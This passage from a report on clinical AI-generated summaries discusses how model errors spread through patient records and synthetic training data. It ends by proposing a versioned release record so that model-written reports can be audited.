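For the example patient, "may reflect early Alzheimer's disease" could reappear in next year's summary as "possible early Alzheimer's disease". A doctor reading it could not tell that the suspicion came from a model rather than a colleague.

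Even correct summaries can make a record harder to use. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues filled up to half of the record with AI-written summaries of earlier notes. At half, the later summary's accuracy rating was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with the same amount of text copied from human notes. Having a model reword the copied notes made almost no difference, so the content of the AI summaries caused the drop, not their style. The drop was modest, about half the usual variation between two runs of the same model.

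Both results support giving the model the source tables from all visits and none of its own earlier reports. A mistake in the first report then can't influence the second. The clinic should also label model-written text in the record, so that other systems can exclude it.

#### Synthetic reports as training data

Errors can spread further when generated reports train another model, as with the unvalidated reports of Chiumento and Liu. The closest figures on how often such data are wrong come from the synthetic reference notes that Fatehi and colleagues used. Claude flagged critical unsupported claims in 9 of 250 test notes (3.6%), including a medication that nobody mentioned in the conversation. If the 9,250 training notes had the same rate, about 330 of them would train the model to add such claims. No clinician confirmed the flags, so the true number could be higher or lower.

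A later prompt may not undo what a model learned from its training data. The prompt specified full section headings, but Gemma used the single-letter headings of its training notes in all 250 cases. It may be just as hard to stop a model from ending reports with a diagnosis once it has learned to do so. It is safer to check and correct the training reports before training, and to remove any that still fail.

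### The release record

The clinic should save a record with each report, showing how the text came about. For the example patient, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source table | Version 3, with age and sex added; volumes from Software A, version 2 |
| Rules | Version 2; cut-offs −1.5 and −2.0 |
| Model | Exact name and version, with temperature and other settings |
| Prompt | Version 5 |
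| Drafts | One, saved unchanged |
| Checks on the draft | 2 of 10 required values correct; 6 of 12 claims not supported; missing PET status |
| Corrections by code | Two sentences replaced, one deleted, two added |
| Reviewer | Name, role, date and minutes spent |
| Reviewer's changes | Age tied to the first visit; visit dates added |
| Checks on the final text | 10 of 10 required values correct; no unsupported claims; PET status present |
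| Release | Date, report version and recipients |

The version numbers matter most when someone later discovers a fault. If Software A outlined some hippocampi badly, the clinic can find every report that used it, correct the tables and notify the recipients. The exact model version matters because a provider can change or withdraw a hosted model, and the same prompt may then produce different reports.

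With the unchanged draft, the clinic can compare what the model wrote with what the reviewer signed. Yesil recommends this comparison because it can show errors that remained after review, which a count of edits can't. Huang and colleagues ask researchers to report omissions, unsupported findings, failed drafts, corrections and editing time. A clinic can collect all of these from its release records, so it should also keep records for rejected drafts, including those it replaced with a template.

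If someone corrects a report after release, the clinic should issue a new version and keep the old one. Anyone who has acted on the old version, or given it to another model, needs to know which sentences changed.
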